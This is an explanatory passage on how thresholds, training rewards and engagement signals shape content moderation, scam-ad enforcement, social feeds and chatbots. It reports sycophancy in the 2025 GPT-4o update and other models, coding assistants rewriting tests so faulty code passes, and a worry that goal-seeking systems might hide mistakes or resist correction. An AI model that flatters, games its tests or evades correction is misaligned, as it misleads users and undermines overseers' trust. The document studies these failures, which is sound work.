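Supporters of the change stress how many people the filters had silenced by mistake. If one removal in ten is a mistake, millions of removals a day include hundreds of thousands of wrongly removed posts. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging had caused many errors and pointed to reports that these included heavy censorship of LGBTQ+ content. It hoped that Meta would apply the lighter restrictions evenly, not only to contentious topics in US politics. FIRE, a US free-speech group, argued that automated systems will always flag some innocent posts, so human review is critical.

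The Oversight Board mostly criticised how Meta made the change. The Board favours a high threshold for restricting speech, under international human rights law. But it found that Meta had announced the changes "hastily" and had published nothing about whether it had first examined their effects on human rights. It asked Meta to assess the effects on LGBTQ+ people, including minors, and on immigrants. It also asked whether relying less on automated detection would do more harm in some countries than in others, especially those in armed conflict.

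The threshold rule supports the Board's concern about uneven effects. Suppose mistakenly removing a post is four times as bad as missing an incitement to violence in a peaceful country, but the two errors are equally bad in a country where mobs are already attacking people. The right threshold is 80 percent in the peaceful country and 50 percent in the violent one, so a single worldwide setting is wrong for at least one of them. Relying on user reports may also have uneven effects, because people who share a hatred have little reason to report posts expressing it.

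Meta also made serious errors under the old system. The Board's 11 cases included three posts from the British riots of summer 2024 that called for violence against immigrants and Muslims. Meta had left all three up, and the Board unanimously ordered their removal. It found that Meta had struggled to recognize incitement in images and had been too slow to use its crisis measures. Better recognition would have helped Meta catch such posts at any removal threshold.

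### The 95 percent rule for scam advertisers

A platform loses revenue when it blocks an ad, whether or not the ad is honest. According to internal Meta documents that Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on in November 2025, the company projected in late 2024 that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10 percent of that year's revenue, or $16 billion (article reproduced in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). Meta also estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud, and that these brought in about $7 billion a year.

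Meta's systems estimate the chance that an advertiser is committing fraud. According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if that chance was at least 95 percent. If the chance was lower but the advertiser was still a likely scammer, Meta charged it more to win ad auctions, a measure it called "penalty bids".

By the threshold rule, a 95 percent threshold suits someone who considers a wrongful ban 19 times as bad as letting a scammer continue. Suppose a classifier correctly gives each of 1,000 advertisers a 90 percent chance of fraud. Then 900 of them are scammers, but the 95 percent threshold bans none of them. Banning all 1,000 would stop the 900 scammers but shut out 100 honest businesses, which this person considers as bad as letting 1,900 scammers continue.

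A better classifier might separate these advertisers into 500 with a 94 percent chance of fraud and 500 with an 86 percent chance. All 1,000 would still fall below the 95 percent threshold, so the same 900 scammers would keep advertising. Greater accuracy would protect people only once it moved some scores past the threshold.

The classifier's potential quality also depends on how much Meta is willing to spend. Most advertisers need only an account with an email address or phone number, a name and a birthdate. According to the documents, verifying every advertiser's identity would cost about $2 billion, and Meta could lose up to 4.8 percent of its revenue by blocking unverified advertisers. Meta decided to verify everyone only where the law required it. Its spokesman Andy Stone replied that verification is "not a silver bullet" and that 70 percent of revenue now comes from advertisers Meta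 considers verified.

### Protecting honest advertisers or protecting revenue

A high threshold for bans can have a good motive, since a wrongful ban could ruin a small business. Meta's limit on lost revenue is harder to explain that way. In the first half of 2025, according to a February document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost more than 0.15 percent of total revenue, or about $135 million. The manager in charge noted that the limit covered revenue from scam ads as well as from harmless ads blocked by mistake. A company worried only about honest advertisers would have no reason to limit how much revenue it lost from scam ads.

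A limit like this can also make a better classifier useless. According to another document, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads with "higher legal risk". If the limit was firm, the team could only have removed ads worth less than 4 percent of that income, even if it had known exactly which ads were scams.

Stone said the 0.15 percent came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He called the 10 percent estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but he gave no corrected figure. Meta's targets give some support to his first claim. It planned to reduce the share of revenue from scams and other banned ads from 10.1 percent in 2024 to 7.3 percent by the end of 2025, a cut far larger than 0.15 percentage points. The limit may have applied only to one team, or Meta may have expected other ads to replace much of the lost revenue.

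The penalty bids can also be read in two ways. They let Meta earn more from each scam ad that still ran, but they also made scams less profitable. Stone said that in testing, scam reports fell and overall ad revenue fell slightly, which would be surprising if the bids were designed to make money from scammers.

The number of strikes Meta allowed is weak evidence that it favoured big customers. A small advertiser could collect at least eight strikes for financial fraud before Meta blocked it, while some large accounts collected more than 500. But an account that runs many more ads will get more strikes at the same rate of wrongdoing.

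Meta's treatment of Chinese advertisers is better evidence, because the company reduced the harm and then let it return. In 2024 it calculated that 19 percent of its advertising revenue from China came from scams and other banned content. A special team cut this to 9 percent in the second half of the year. Meta then paused the team's work after what a document called a "follow-up from Zuck", and later disbanded the team. By mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16 percent. When a staff member asked whether Meta would punish the large agencies behind many of the banned ads, a colleague said no because "the revenue impact is too high".

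Meta had already halved the problem, so a lack of skill does not explain why it came back. Stone said that the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere. Moving staff to worse problems elsewhere could be reasonable, but it would not explain the colleague's answer.

Some scam ads got through because Meta's rules didn't cover them, not because of the removal threshold. After police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, Meta's staff found that only 23 percent broke the company's rules. The others, which included ads for fake concert tickets, violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". A classifier that applied the rules perfectly would have left them up, even with a low threshold. Meta also ignored or wrongly rejected 96 percent of valid user reports about scam messages in 2023, which could reflect poor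 tools, too few staff or both.

### Lawsuits, fines and the platform's threshold

Two lawsuits have since used the documents as evidence. *California County Suing Meta Over Scam Ads* (Insurance Journal, 2026) describes a suit that Santa Clara County filed in May. The county alleges that Meta set up "guardrails" to block anti-scam efforts that cost too much. In October, Rhode Island became the first state to bring such a case. *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising* (Horwitz and Paul, 2026) reports that Meta called that suit "unfounded" and said it had removed more than 159 million scam ads. Both complaints draw on the Reuters reporting, so they add little independent evidence about what Meta wanted. The number of removals doesn't settle that question either, because it doesn't show how many scam ads remained.

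After its own investigation, the European Commission faulted Meta on December 3, 2026, for failing to detect fake accounts that post scam ads in bulk and for giving users poor tools to report them (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Those could be failures of competence, but the Commission also found that the risk had stayed much the same through four of Meta's annual risk assessments, which makes ignorance a less likely explanation. Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026) quotes the Associated Press as reporting that Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, which are not final.

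The Commission could fine Meta up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover, or almost $10 billion at its 2024 revenue. Meta's documents had anticipated penalties of up to $1 billion for scam ads. A large enough penalty can lead a platform to lower its removal threshold without changing its classifier. If fines made each missed scammer 19 times as expensive for a company with a 95 percent threshold, missing a scammer would cost it as much as removing a legitimate advertiser, and its threshold would fall to 50 percent.

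Taiwan has tried something close to this. It told Meta that it had to verify all advertisers and pay $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profits there, and the company complied. Taiwan's government reports that investment scam ads fell by 96 percent, though the government also built its own system to scan for them and a portal where citizens can report them. In Meta's tests, verification led to an immediate reduction of up to 29 percent in the markets that required it. Some of the blocked ads went instead to users in countries where Meta did not face the same fine.

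### When the raters disagree

To train or test a classifier, a company needs correctly labeled posts, and it usually gets them by paying several people to label each one. When they disagree, it uses the majority's label. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) argues that using the majority's label implicitly determines whose judgment counts.

Suppose ten people rate 100 comments. All ten agree on 70, but on the other 30, the same four raters find the comment abusive and the other six do not. A classifier that always matches the majority scores 100 percent against the majority's ratings but only 70 percent against those of the four. If those four belong to the group that the comments insult, the classifier fails the people it most needs to protect, and more training on the majority's ratings will not help them.

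Gordon and colleagues report that, in one set of comments, more than a third of raters on average disagreed with any judgment that a comment was toxic, even after the researchers had allowed for careless labelling. They also cite a classifier that ranked a toxic comment above a harmless one 95 percent of the time when tested against majority labels, but 73 percent of the time when the minority's labels were also counted. Guessing would achieve 50 percent.

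A score of 60 percent can therefore reflect the software's uncertainty about what a comment means, such as whether a threat is a joke, which a better classifier would reduce. It can also reflect disagreement among people. If 60 percent of people would call the comment abusive and 40 percent would not, even the best possible classifier would give the same score.

Jury learning makes the choice of raters explicit. The software learns to predict how each individual rater would label a new comment. A moderator then specifies a jury, for example six men and six women divided evenly among four ethnic groups. The system repeatedly draws raters who fit the description, predicts each one's verdict and combines the results. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a decision. Because it models individuals, it can predict disagreement among women or among Black raters.

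Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries. The moderators included 2.9 times as many non-white jurors, and 31.5 times as many non-binary jurors, as the original dataset would have supplied. These juries changed the verdict on 14 percent of comments, which reflects a change in whose standard applies. There was also a gain in skill, because the researchers' system predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier.

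Someone still has to choose the jury. A platform that wanted to leave insults up could pick jurors who rarely object to them, although it would then have to record that choice. Deliberation doesn't remove disagreement. Oversight Board members hear arguments and study each case, yet of the 11 posts in their April 2025 summary, they split over six, which dealt with gender identity, apartheid symbols and migration.

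### Models that read the policy

A conventional classifier learns the policy from thousands of labelled examples, so changing a rule means labelling new examples and training again. Newer language models can take the written policy as input. OpenAI released one such model, gpt-oss-safeguard, in 2025, in versions with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) lists it among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for models of this type, gives gpt-oss-safeguard a policy as instructions and then a conversation to judge. A platform could change its rules by editing the instructions, and could publish them for outsiders to read.

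Some specialized moderation models adapt poorly to new policies. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) tested models on images under five different policies. Llama Guard, a specialized model, scored 100 under one policy, 42 under another and zero under the other three. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose model, scored between 21 and 71. A good score under one policy is therefore poor evidence that a model will follow another.

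*AdaGuard* (2026) trained models to follow rules that users write. Its 4-billion-parameter model judged 89 percent of cases correctly. With policies of 51 to 100 rules, the 8-billion-parameter model judged 88 percent of cases correctly but identified exactly the right set of broken rules in only 77 percent. So in at least 11 percent of cases, it reached the right verdict but made at least one error in identifying the broken rules, which would matter to someone who wants to know which rule they broke.

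Majumdar and colleagues tested general-purpose models on real posts from Bluesky, giving them the platform's policy along with more detailed rules from the company that automates some of its labels. On 1,000 random posts, the best model, Gemini 3.5, caught 67 percent of the harmful ones, and 55 percent of the posts it flagged were harmful. Bluesky's own system caught only 12 percent but flagged no harmless posts. Majumdar and colleagues conclude that the models do much better, using the F1 score, which combines precision P and the share caught R:

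F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R).

Gemini has an F1 score of 0.60 and Bluesky's system 0.22, but F1 has a built-in weighting of missed posts against wrongful flags. About 27 of the 1,000 posts were harmful. Gemini caught about 15 more of them than Bluesky's system did, and wrongly flagged about 15 harmless posts. A platform that considers a wrongful flag worse than a missed post would prefer Bluesky's existing system despite its lower score. These counts are rough because so few posts were harmful.

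For this test, two of the researchers labelled each post and a third resolved disagreements. These labels served as the correct answers, so the scores measure agreement with the researchers' reading of Bluesky's policy.

The instructions' wording also affected how readily the models flagged posts. With only short definitions of each type of harmful content, they flagged far more posts than the researchers did. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved their flagging rate. A longer policy can thus act like a higher threshold, even though nobody has chosen a number. An auditor can read the policy, but has to test the model to find out how much doubt would stop a removal. A separate probability score would make that easier to inspect, for the reasons Gans gave about medical software.

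The platform also has to choose how much to spend. Running Gemini on the benchmark's 4,000 posts cost between $26 and $49, or about a cent per post. At that price, checking 100 billion posts would cost about $1 billion, and Facebook and Instagram users produce hundreds of billions every quarter. A platform could use a cheaper model, which in this test was somewhat less accurate on random posts, or send only suspicious posts to the expensive one.

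Two models can also apply the same policy differently. Majumdar and colleagues asked Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 to cite the rules behind their decisions. When the models disagreed about whether a post was rude or acceptable, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness, and Qwen more often cited the exceptions to it. The cited rules may not be what drove either decision, but they show where the policy is unclear. Bluesky could make the exceptions broader or narrower, and both models might then agree, but it would first have to decide how much rudeness to allow.

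## Chatbots and feeds trained on what users reward

After moderation software removes the posts that break the rules, a ranking algorithm selects which of the rest each person sees. It usually predicts what the person will click, share or reply to, and shows more of that. Chatbots learn partly from people's ratings of their answers. But people click on things they later wish they had skipped, and they may rate an answer highly because it flatters them. Both kinds of software therefore usually learn what users choose in the moment, which is easier to record than what they would want on reflection.

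### Chips and salad

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) describe a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest was hoping somebody would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

Their model divides each user into an impulsive "system 1" and a "system 2" that thinks ahead. After each post, there is a probability p that system 1 wants another, in which case the user scrolls on without thinking. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 gets an average value v from each post while it is interested, and loses W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each post it remains interested with probability q. Once its interest ends, the user keeps scrolling only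 for as long as system 1 wants more, gaining nothing and losing W each time. On average, a visit lasts

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

posts and is worth

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

to the user, as judged by system 2. In both formulas the first term covers the posts that system 2 wanted and the second covers the scrolling afterwards. If S would be negative, the user stays away.

The table uses invented numbers, with v at 1.5 and W at 1. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content.

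| Feed | Posts wanted | Extra posts | Length of visit | Worth to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (q = 0.9, p = 0) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| More moreish (p = 0.8) | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| More moreish still (p = 5/6) | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Too moreish (p = 0.9) | 10 | 9 | No visit | 0 |
| More interesting (q = 0.93, p = 0) | 14 | 0 | 14 | 7 |

When visits grow from 10 posts to 14, a platform can't tell from their length whether it has made users better or worse off. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only its feed's moreishness, or how strongly the feed tempts users to keep scrolling, the feed with the longest visits has no value to the user. If the platform makes the feed any more moreish, the user abruptly quits, even though every measure of engagement had been rising until then.

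Some moreishness can be good, because posts that grab people are often enjoyable too. Suppose v rises with p, from 1.5 at p = 0 towards 1.9 at p = 1. The best feed for the user then has p = 0.5 and is worth 6 to them. The feed with the longest visits has p at about 0.9. The user stays for almost 19 posts, and the visit is again worth nothing to them.

Better prediction of clicks could make this harm worse, because it would help the platform find the most moreish posts. By system 2's standard, the result is a value failure of the software. Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform that wants only to please its users. For such a platform, the result is also a competence failure, because the platform has misunderstood what clicks mean. A platform that sells advertising has less reason to correct the misunderstanding.

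Treating system 2's preferences as the real ones is also a choice of reference standard. Somebody who spends an evening watching silly videos may have wanted to do that, and, as with the speeding driver, we can't tell from their behaviour alone.

### What Twitter showed people and what they said they wanted

One way to learn more about what users want is to ask them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, recruited 806 users of Twitter, now X, in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first 10 tweets the ranking algorithm picked for each person and the 10 newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it. Comparing the algorithm's picks with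 the newest tweets separates the algorithm's effect from the effect of people's choices about whom to follow.

The table shows how the algorithm's picks differed from the newest tweets. The unit is the standard deviation, which measures how much the newest tweets varied among themselves.

| Outcome, as judged by the reader | Difference |
|---|---|
| Author's anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author's anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
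| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's experiments had found that this kind of ranking made people spend more time on the platform. For political tweets, however, survey respondents preferred the latest posts from accounts they followed. Across all tweets they slightly preferred the algorithm's picks, so the conflict between clicks and considered wishes seems to be concentrated in politics. Survey answers are also an imperfect record of considered wishes, since people may say they dislike angry posts because that is the respectable answer.

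Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed that ranked the same 20 or so tweets by each person's answers. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the algorithm's feed. Almost all of the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from showing fewer tweets by the reader's political opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side, while hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. A feed that followed users' stated wishes could therefore show people less from those they disagree with, which would be a failure by a standard that values contact between the two sides. When they broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile tweet, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more of their own side. A real platform also has far more than 20 tweets to choose from, so it might find civil posts by opponents that people would be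 glad to read.

The audit recorded reactions to single tweets, and those reactions may not last. Milli and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of ranking algorithms on how much people disliked the other side, over periods of up to three months.

A newer study suggests how the software may learn the wrong preference. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users about their basic values, such as caring for others or respecting tradition, and compared the answers with the values that posts in their feeds expressed. On a scale from −1 to 1, users' values had an average correlation of 0.30 with posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the subset of those posts that X's algorithm promoted. In a repeat of the study, the correlation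 with promoted posts was −0.20 for Democrats and slightly positive for Republicans.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are partly responsible. People like and repost what they agree with, but often reply to argue. According to code that Twitter published in 2023, the algorithm can give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that weight, and with other reactions equal, a post with a 4 percent chance of provoking a reply outranks one that the user is certain to like. An algorithm that predicted replies better would then show the user more posts to argue with. This explanation is tentative because replies made up less than 7 percent of the recorded engagement and nobody has yet tested the idea in an experiment.

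### A chatbot update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

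OpenAI trains its models by scoring their answers on several reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

An invented example shows how a change of weights can do this. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80 percent, the honest answer scores higher overall, 7.4 to 6.6. At 60 percent, the flattering answer does, 7.2 to 6.8. The model learns to flatter once the main signal's share falls below two thirds, although nobody has told it to. A more capable model trained on the same weights would find the flattering answer more reliably.

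By OpenAI's own standard this was a failure, because the company's written rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy. The model's aims had changed, apparently without OpenAI intending it, so the developer's failure was one of competence. The decision to release the update also involved a judgment about priorities. Some expert testers had said that the model felt "slightly off", and OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, but the company went ahead because the users who tried the update liked it. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

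OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. As in Optum's case, the quick response suggests the problem was a mistake, although restoring an existing version was also easy.

### What flattery does to people

Other chatbots flattered users too. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, and found that they endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had voted that the writer was in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time on average.

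Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set either to flatter them or not. Those given the flattering version rated themselves about 25 percent more in the right and were about 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. In the other two, people imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a single reply, and the effects were two to three times as large. It made no significant difference whether the reply sounded human or mechanical, or whether participants thought it came from a person or an AI.

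Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do after one conversation, but did not follow up to see whether those people apologized. They also compared two chatbots with each other, so their results don't show whether a flattering chatbot is worse than no advice.

Participants nevertheless trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. In a preprint that covered two of the experiments, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that people rated its answers about 9 percent higher in quality. Even a developer that only wants to please its users will tend to produce a flattering chatbot if it trains on such ratings, which don't include the views of the other person in the quarrel.

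Flattery can also mislead people about facts. According to *SWAY* (2026), Batista and Griffiths found that sycophantic models make users more confident in their existing beliefs without necessarily bringing them closer to the truth.

### Registering the error and agreeing anyway

A chatbot that agrees with a false statement may lack the knowledge to correct it. Researchers can check this by asking the same question twice, once plainly and once with a remark such as "I think the answer is X", where X is wrong. If the model answers correctly the first time and gives X the second time, lack of knowledge doesn't explain the error. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* uses this comparison to separate the errors that users' stated beliefs cause from those the model makes anyway.

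Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, studied the internals of twelve downloadable language models. Such models contain hundreds or thousands of "attention heads", components that carry information from one part of a text to another. In each model, many of the heads that responded most strongly to false statements were also among those that responded most strongly when a user asserted something false. Silencing these shared heads in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, raised its rate of agreeing with users' false beliefs from 28 to 81 percent, but barely changed its accuracy in judging statements on their own, which went from 69 to 70 percent.

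Pandey writes that sycophancy would be a "competence failure" if the model couldn't tell true from false, and concludes that these models register the error and agree anyway. There is strong evidence that resisting a user and judging a fact depend on partly different components, though it is weaker in some models than in others. Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 50 percent both before and after Pandey silenced the heads, which is what guessing would achieve if half the statements were true. Silencing the heads did not have the same effect in the 70-billion-parameter models, probably because other components duplicate their work, so Pandey used other kinds of intervention there.

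A model can also register an error but weigh it incorrectly. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) argues that models defer to users for the same reason they respond to any new information in a conversation, but give the user's word too much weight. Suppose a model considers answer A four times as likely as answer B, and the user says B. If users are three times as likely to say B when B is right as when A is right, the odds become 4 to 3 and the model should still answer A. A model that assumes users are ten times as likely will answer B. A model that correctly favours A but has learned to seek approval will also answer B. Misjudging the evidence is a competence failure, like the overconfident driver's, while seeking approval is a value failure, like the hurried driver's.

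Adding a statement from a reliable source that contradicts the user can help distinguish the two explanations. A model that optimizes only for approval should still side with the user, whereas one that gives too much weight to whatever it reads may side with the source. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* found that models more often sided with the source, which suggests that poor weighing of evidence accounts for much of their deference on factual questions. It is a less convincing explanation of why chatbots take people's side in quarrels, where there is often no fact at issue for the user's word to support.

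The paper also warns that reducing sycophancy may make models less responsive to information in general. A chatbot that never gave way to users would also reject their valid corrections.

### Misalignment or an ordinary defect

The writer Ozy Brennan argues in *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* that many of the mistakes people cite as proof that AI is stupid, and therefore harmless, come from wrong goals. Brennan uses "goal" to mean what training has taught a system to do, with no claim about its inner life. In Brennan's example, a military drone shoots a child. The drone may have aimed badly or misread its camera images. But if every soldier in its training data wore a hat and every civilian was bareheaded, it may have learned to shoot people with hats, in which case better aim would make it more dangerous.

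Brennan applies this to chatbots that invent facts. Training rewards a lucky guess but gives nothing for "I don't know", so the model learns to guess. The threshold rule makes the point exact. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and "I don't know" earns 0, a model with a chance p of being right should answer when

p > c / (1 + c).

Guessing raises the expected score at any chance of being right above zero if wrong answers carry no penalty, but only above 75 percent if the penalty is 3 points. Two models with the same knowledge will therefore differ in how often they invent facts if their developers penalized errors differently. Gaps in knowledge still contribute to the errors, because a model with more knowledge would have less need to guess.

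Brennan also gives the example of programming assistants that rewrite a test so that faulty code passes it. They could have left the test alone, but training rewarded them for passing. Brennan grants that a coding assistant may also sincerely try to do what the user wants but fail to understand, for instance, that an app for teaching children to read shouldn't have written instructions, and this would be a competence failure.

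A reader of the essay objected that by this reasoning any departure from ideal behaviour is misalignment, including an ordinary bug. The reader valued the concept because it identified a new kind of risk, a machine that behaves as if it were hostile, and thought most of Brennan's examples were only "the normal way in which software is hard". On this view, a chatbot that has learned a habit of agreeing needs better training, just as a program with a bug needs better code.

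The two descriptions are compatible, as they were for Ted's résumé screener. But the reader has a point that the word "goal" implies a lot. A drone that shoots people with hats might have that as its goal, or it might be built to find soldiers and wrongly treat hats as proof. If it holds fire once it has clear evidence that the person in the hat is a child, it was using the hat only as an unreliable sign that someone is a soldier.

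A chatbot that only has a habit of agreeing should likewise do no more than agree. One that pursued approval as a goal might find new ways to get it, such as hiding a mistake that would earn it a thumbs-down. Brennan worries most about systems that pursue such goals, because they might also act to keep those goals when developers try to correct them. Greater capability would make these systems more dangerous, but it might have little effect on a habit of agreeing.

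### Consistent and inconsistent errors

To find out how failures change as models become more capable, Hägele and colleagues split a model's average error over many attempts at the same task into bias and variance:

error = bias² + variance.

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared error of 9, all of it bias. A model that gives 7 half the time and 13 the other half is right on average, so its squared error of 9 is all variance. A model that alternates between 11 and 15 has an average answer of 13, which gives a squared bias of 9, a variance of 4 and a total error of 13. Hägele and colleagues call variance divided by total error the "error-incoherence", which is 0, 1 and 0.31 for these three models. For multiple-choice questions, they used a related formula based on the probabilities of the answers.

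The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included answering science and general knowledge questions, repairing real software, and answering safety questions, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. In a separate experiment, they trained small models of various sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface.

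Errors became less consistent as models reasoned or acted for longer. Difficulty doesn't fully explain this, although questions that take longer are usually harder. When the researchers split attempts at the same question into shorter and longer ones, the longer ones were much less consistent but about equally accurate.

The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose, and those results were noisy. In the experiment with the mathematical surface, increasing model size reduced bias faster than variance, as if the models learned the right goal before they learned to pursue it consistently.

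Averaging many answers to the same question reduced variance and left bias unchanged, as theory predicts. An agent that has already deleted a file or sent a payment can't average its attempts.

The finding about size may come from the measure itself. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) points out that whenever a model's most common answer to a question is right, the formula counts all of its errors as variance. If m is the share of attempts that give the most common answer and r is the share that give the right one, incoherence on a multiple-choice question is roughly

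(1 − m) / (1 − r).

A small model that gives the same wrong answer 60 times in 100 and the right one 30 times scores 0.4/0.7, or 0.57. A larger model that is right 99 times in 100 scores 1, the maximum, although it is far more consistent. On this measure, the largest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were more incoherent than the smallest. On four alternative measures, incoherence fell from the smallest model to the largest in every family tested.

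This flaw doesn't seem to explain the finding about long reasoning. Models are right less often on the questions that take them longest. That should lower their score on this measure, but the score rose.

### Why bias is not a value failure

Hägele and colleagues' description of failures dominated by bias as the steady pursuit of a wrong objective doesn't fit the camera that always misses pedestrians at dusk, which is biased but has no bad aims. Bad aims can also produce variance. A chatbot that flatters half of the people who describe the same quarrel and is frank with the other half is inconsistent, but it may still have learned to flatter from the ratings it was trained on.

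Hägele and colleagues partly separate bad aims from lack of skill by splitting bias itself into two parts. The first is the gap between what a model does on average and what its training rewarded. The second is the gap between what the training rewarded and what its designers intended. The GPT-4o update had the second gap, because its training rewarded approval when OpenAI wanted good answers. Better learning reduces the first gap but not the second. Where developers have specified the training goal badly, Hägele and colleagues expect the second gap to make up most of the error as models become more capable.

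Their experiments did not test this, because they chose tasks with clear right answers and believe the training goals fit those tasks. The second gap would also miss some value failures. It measures results against what the designers intended, so it would be zero for a feed whose designers wanted long visits and got them.

### Newer models and stronger reasoning

Tests on more recent models give more direct evidence about whether capability reduces sycophancy. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) gave models probability problems together with a wrong answer from the user, presented in three ways. The most disruptive version reduced performance by an average of 34 percent, compared with 11 and 7 percent for the other two. How well a model resisted these suggestions was only weakly related to how well it reasoned without them. Gemini 3 Flash resisted best. DeepSeek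 V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus were among the best at the problems themselves, but were highly vulnerable when the wrong answer came with a misleading justification written by another model. Some of this may be genuine persuasion rather than sycophancy, since a plausible false argument can also fool a person who has no wish to please.

Letting a model reason before it answers has mixed effects. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026), reasoning made three models less likely to switch from a correct answer to an uncertain one when the user stated a false belief. But when the models had been uncertain at first, reasoning made all three more likely to adopt the user's error. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) found that a reasoning model's internal activity shows, step by step, how strongly it leans towards the user's wrong answer, so a developer might catch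 the error before the model finishes.

Changing what training rewards has had a larger effect. Pandey trained two models to prefer answers that didn't give way to the user over ones that did, which cut sycophancy by 93 percent in one model and 46 percent in the other. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B flattered users a tenth as often as Llama 3.1 70B, although the two started from the same base model and differed only in their later training. In both cases the models already had an internal signal that marks a statement as false before the new training, so their behaviour could change without their first learning to recognize what was wrong, as with Tesla's rolling stops.
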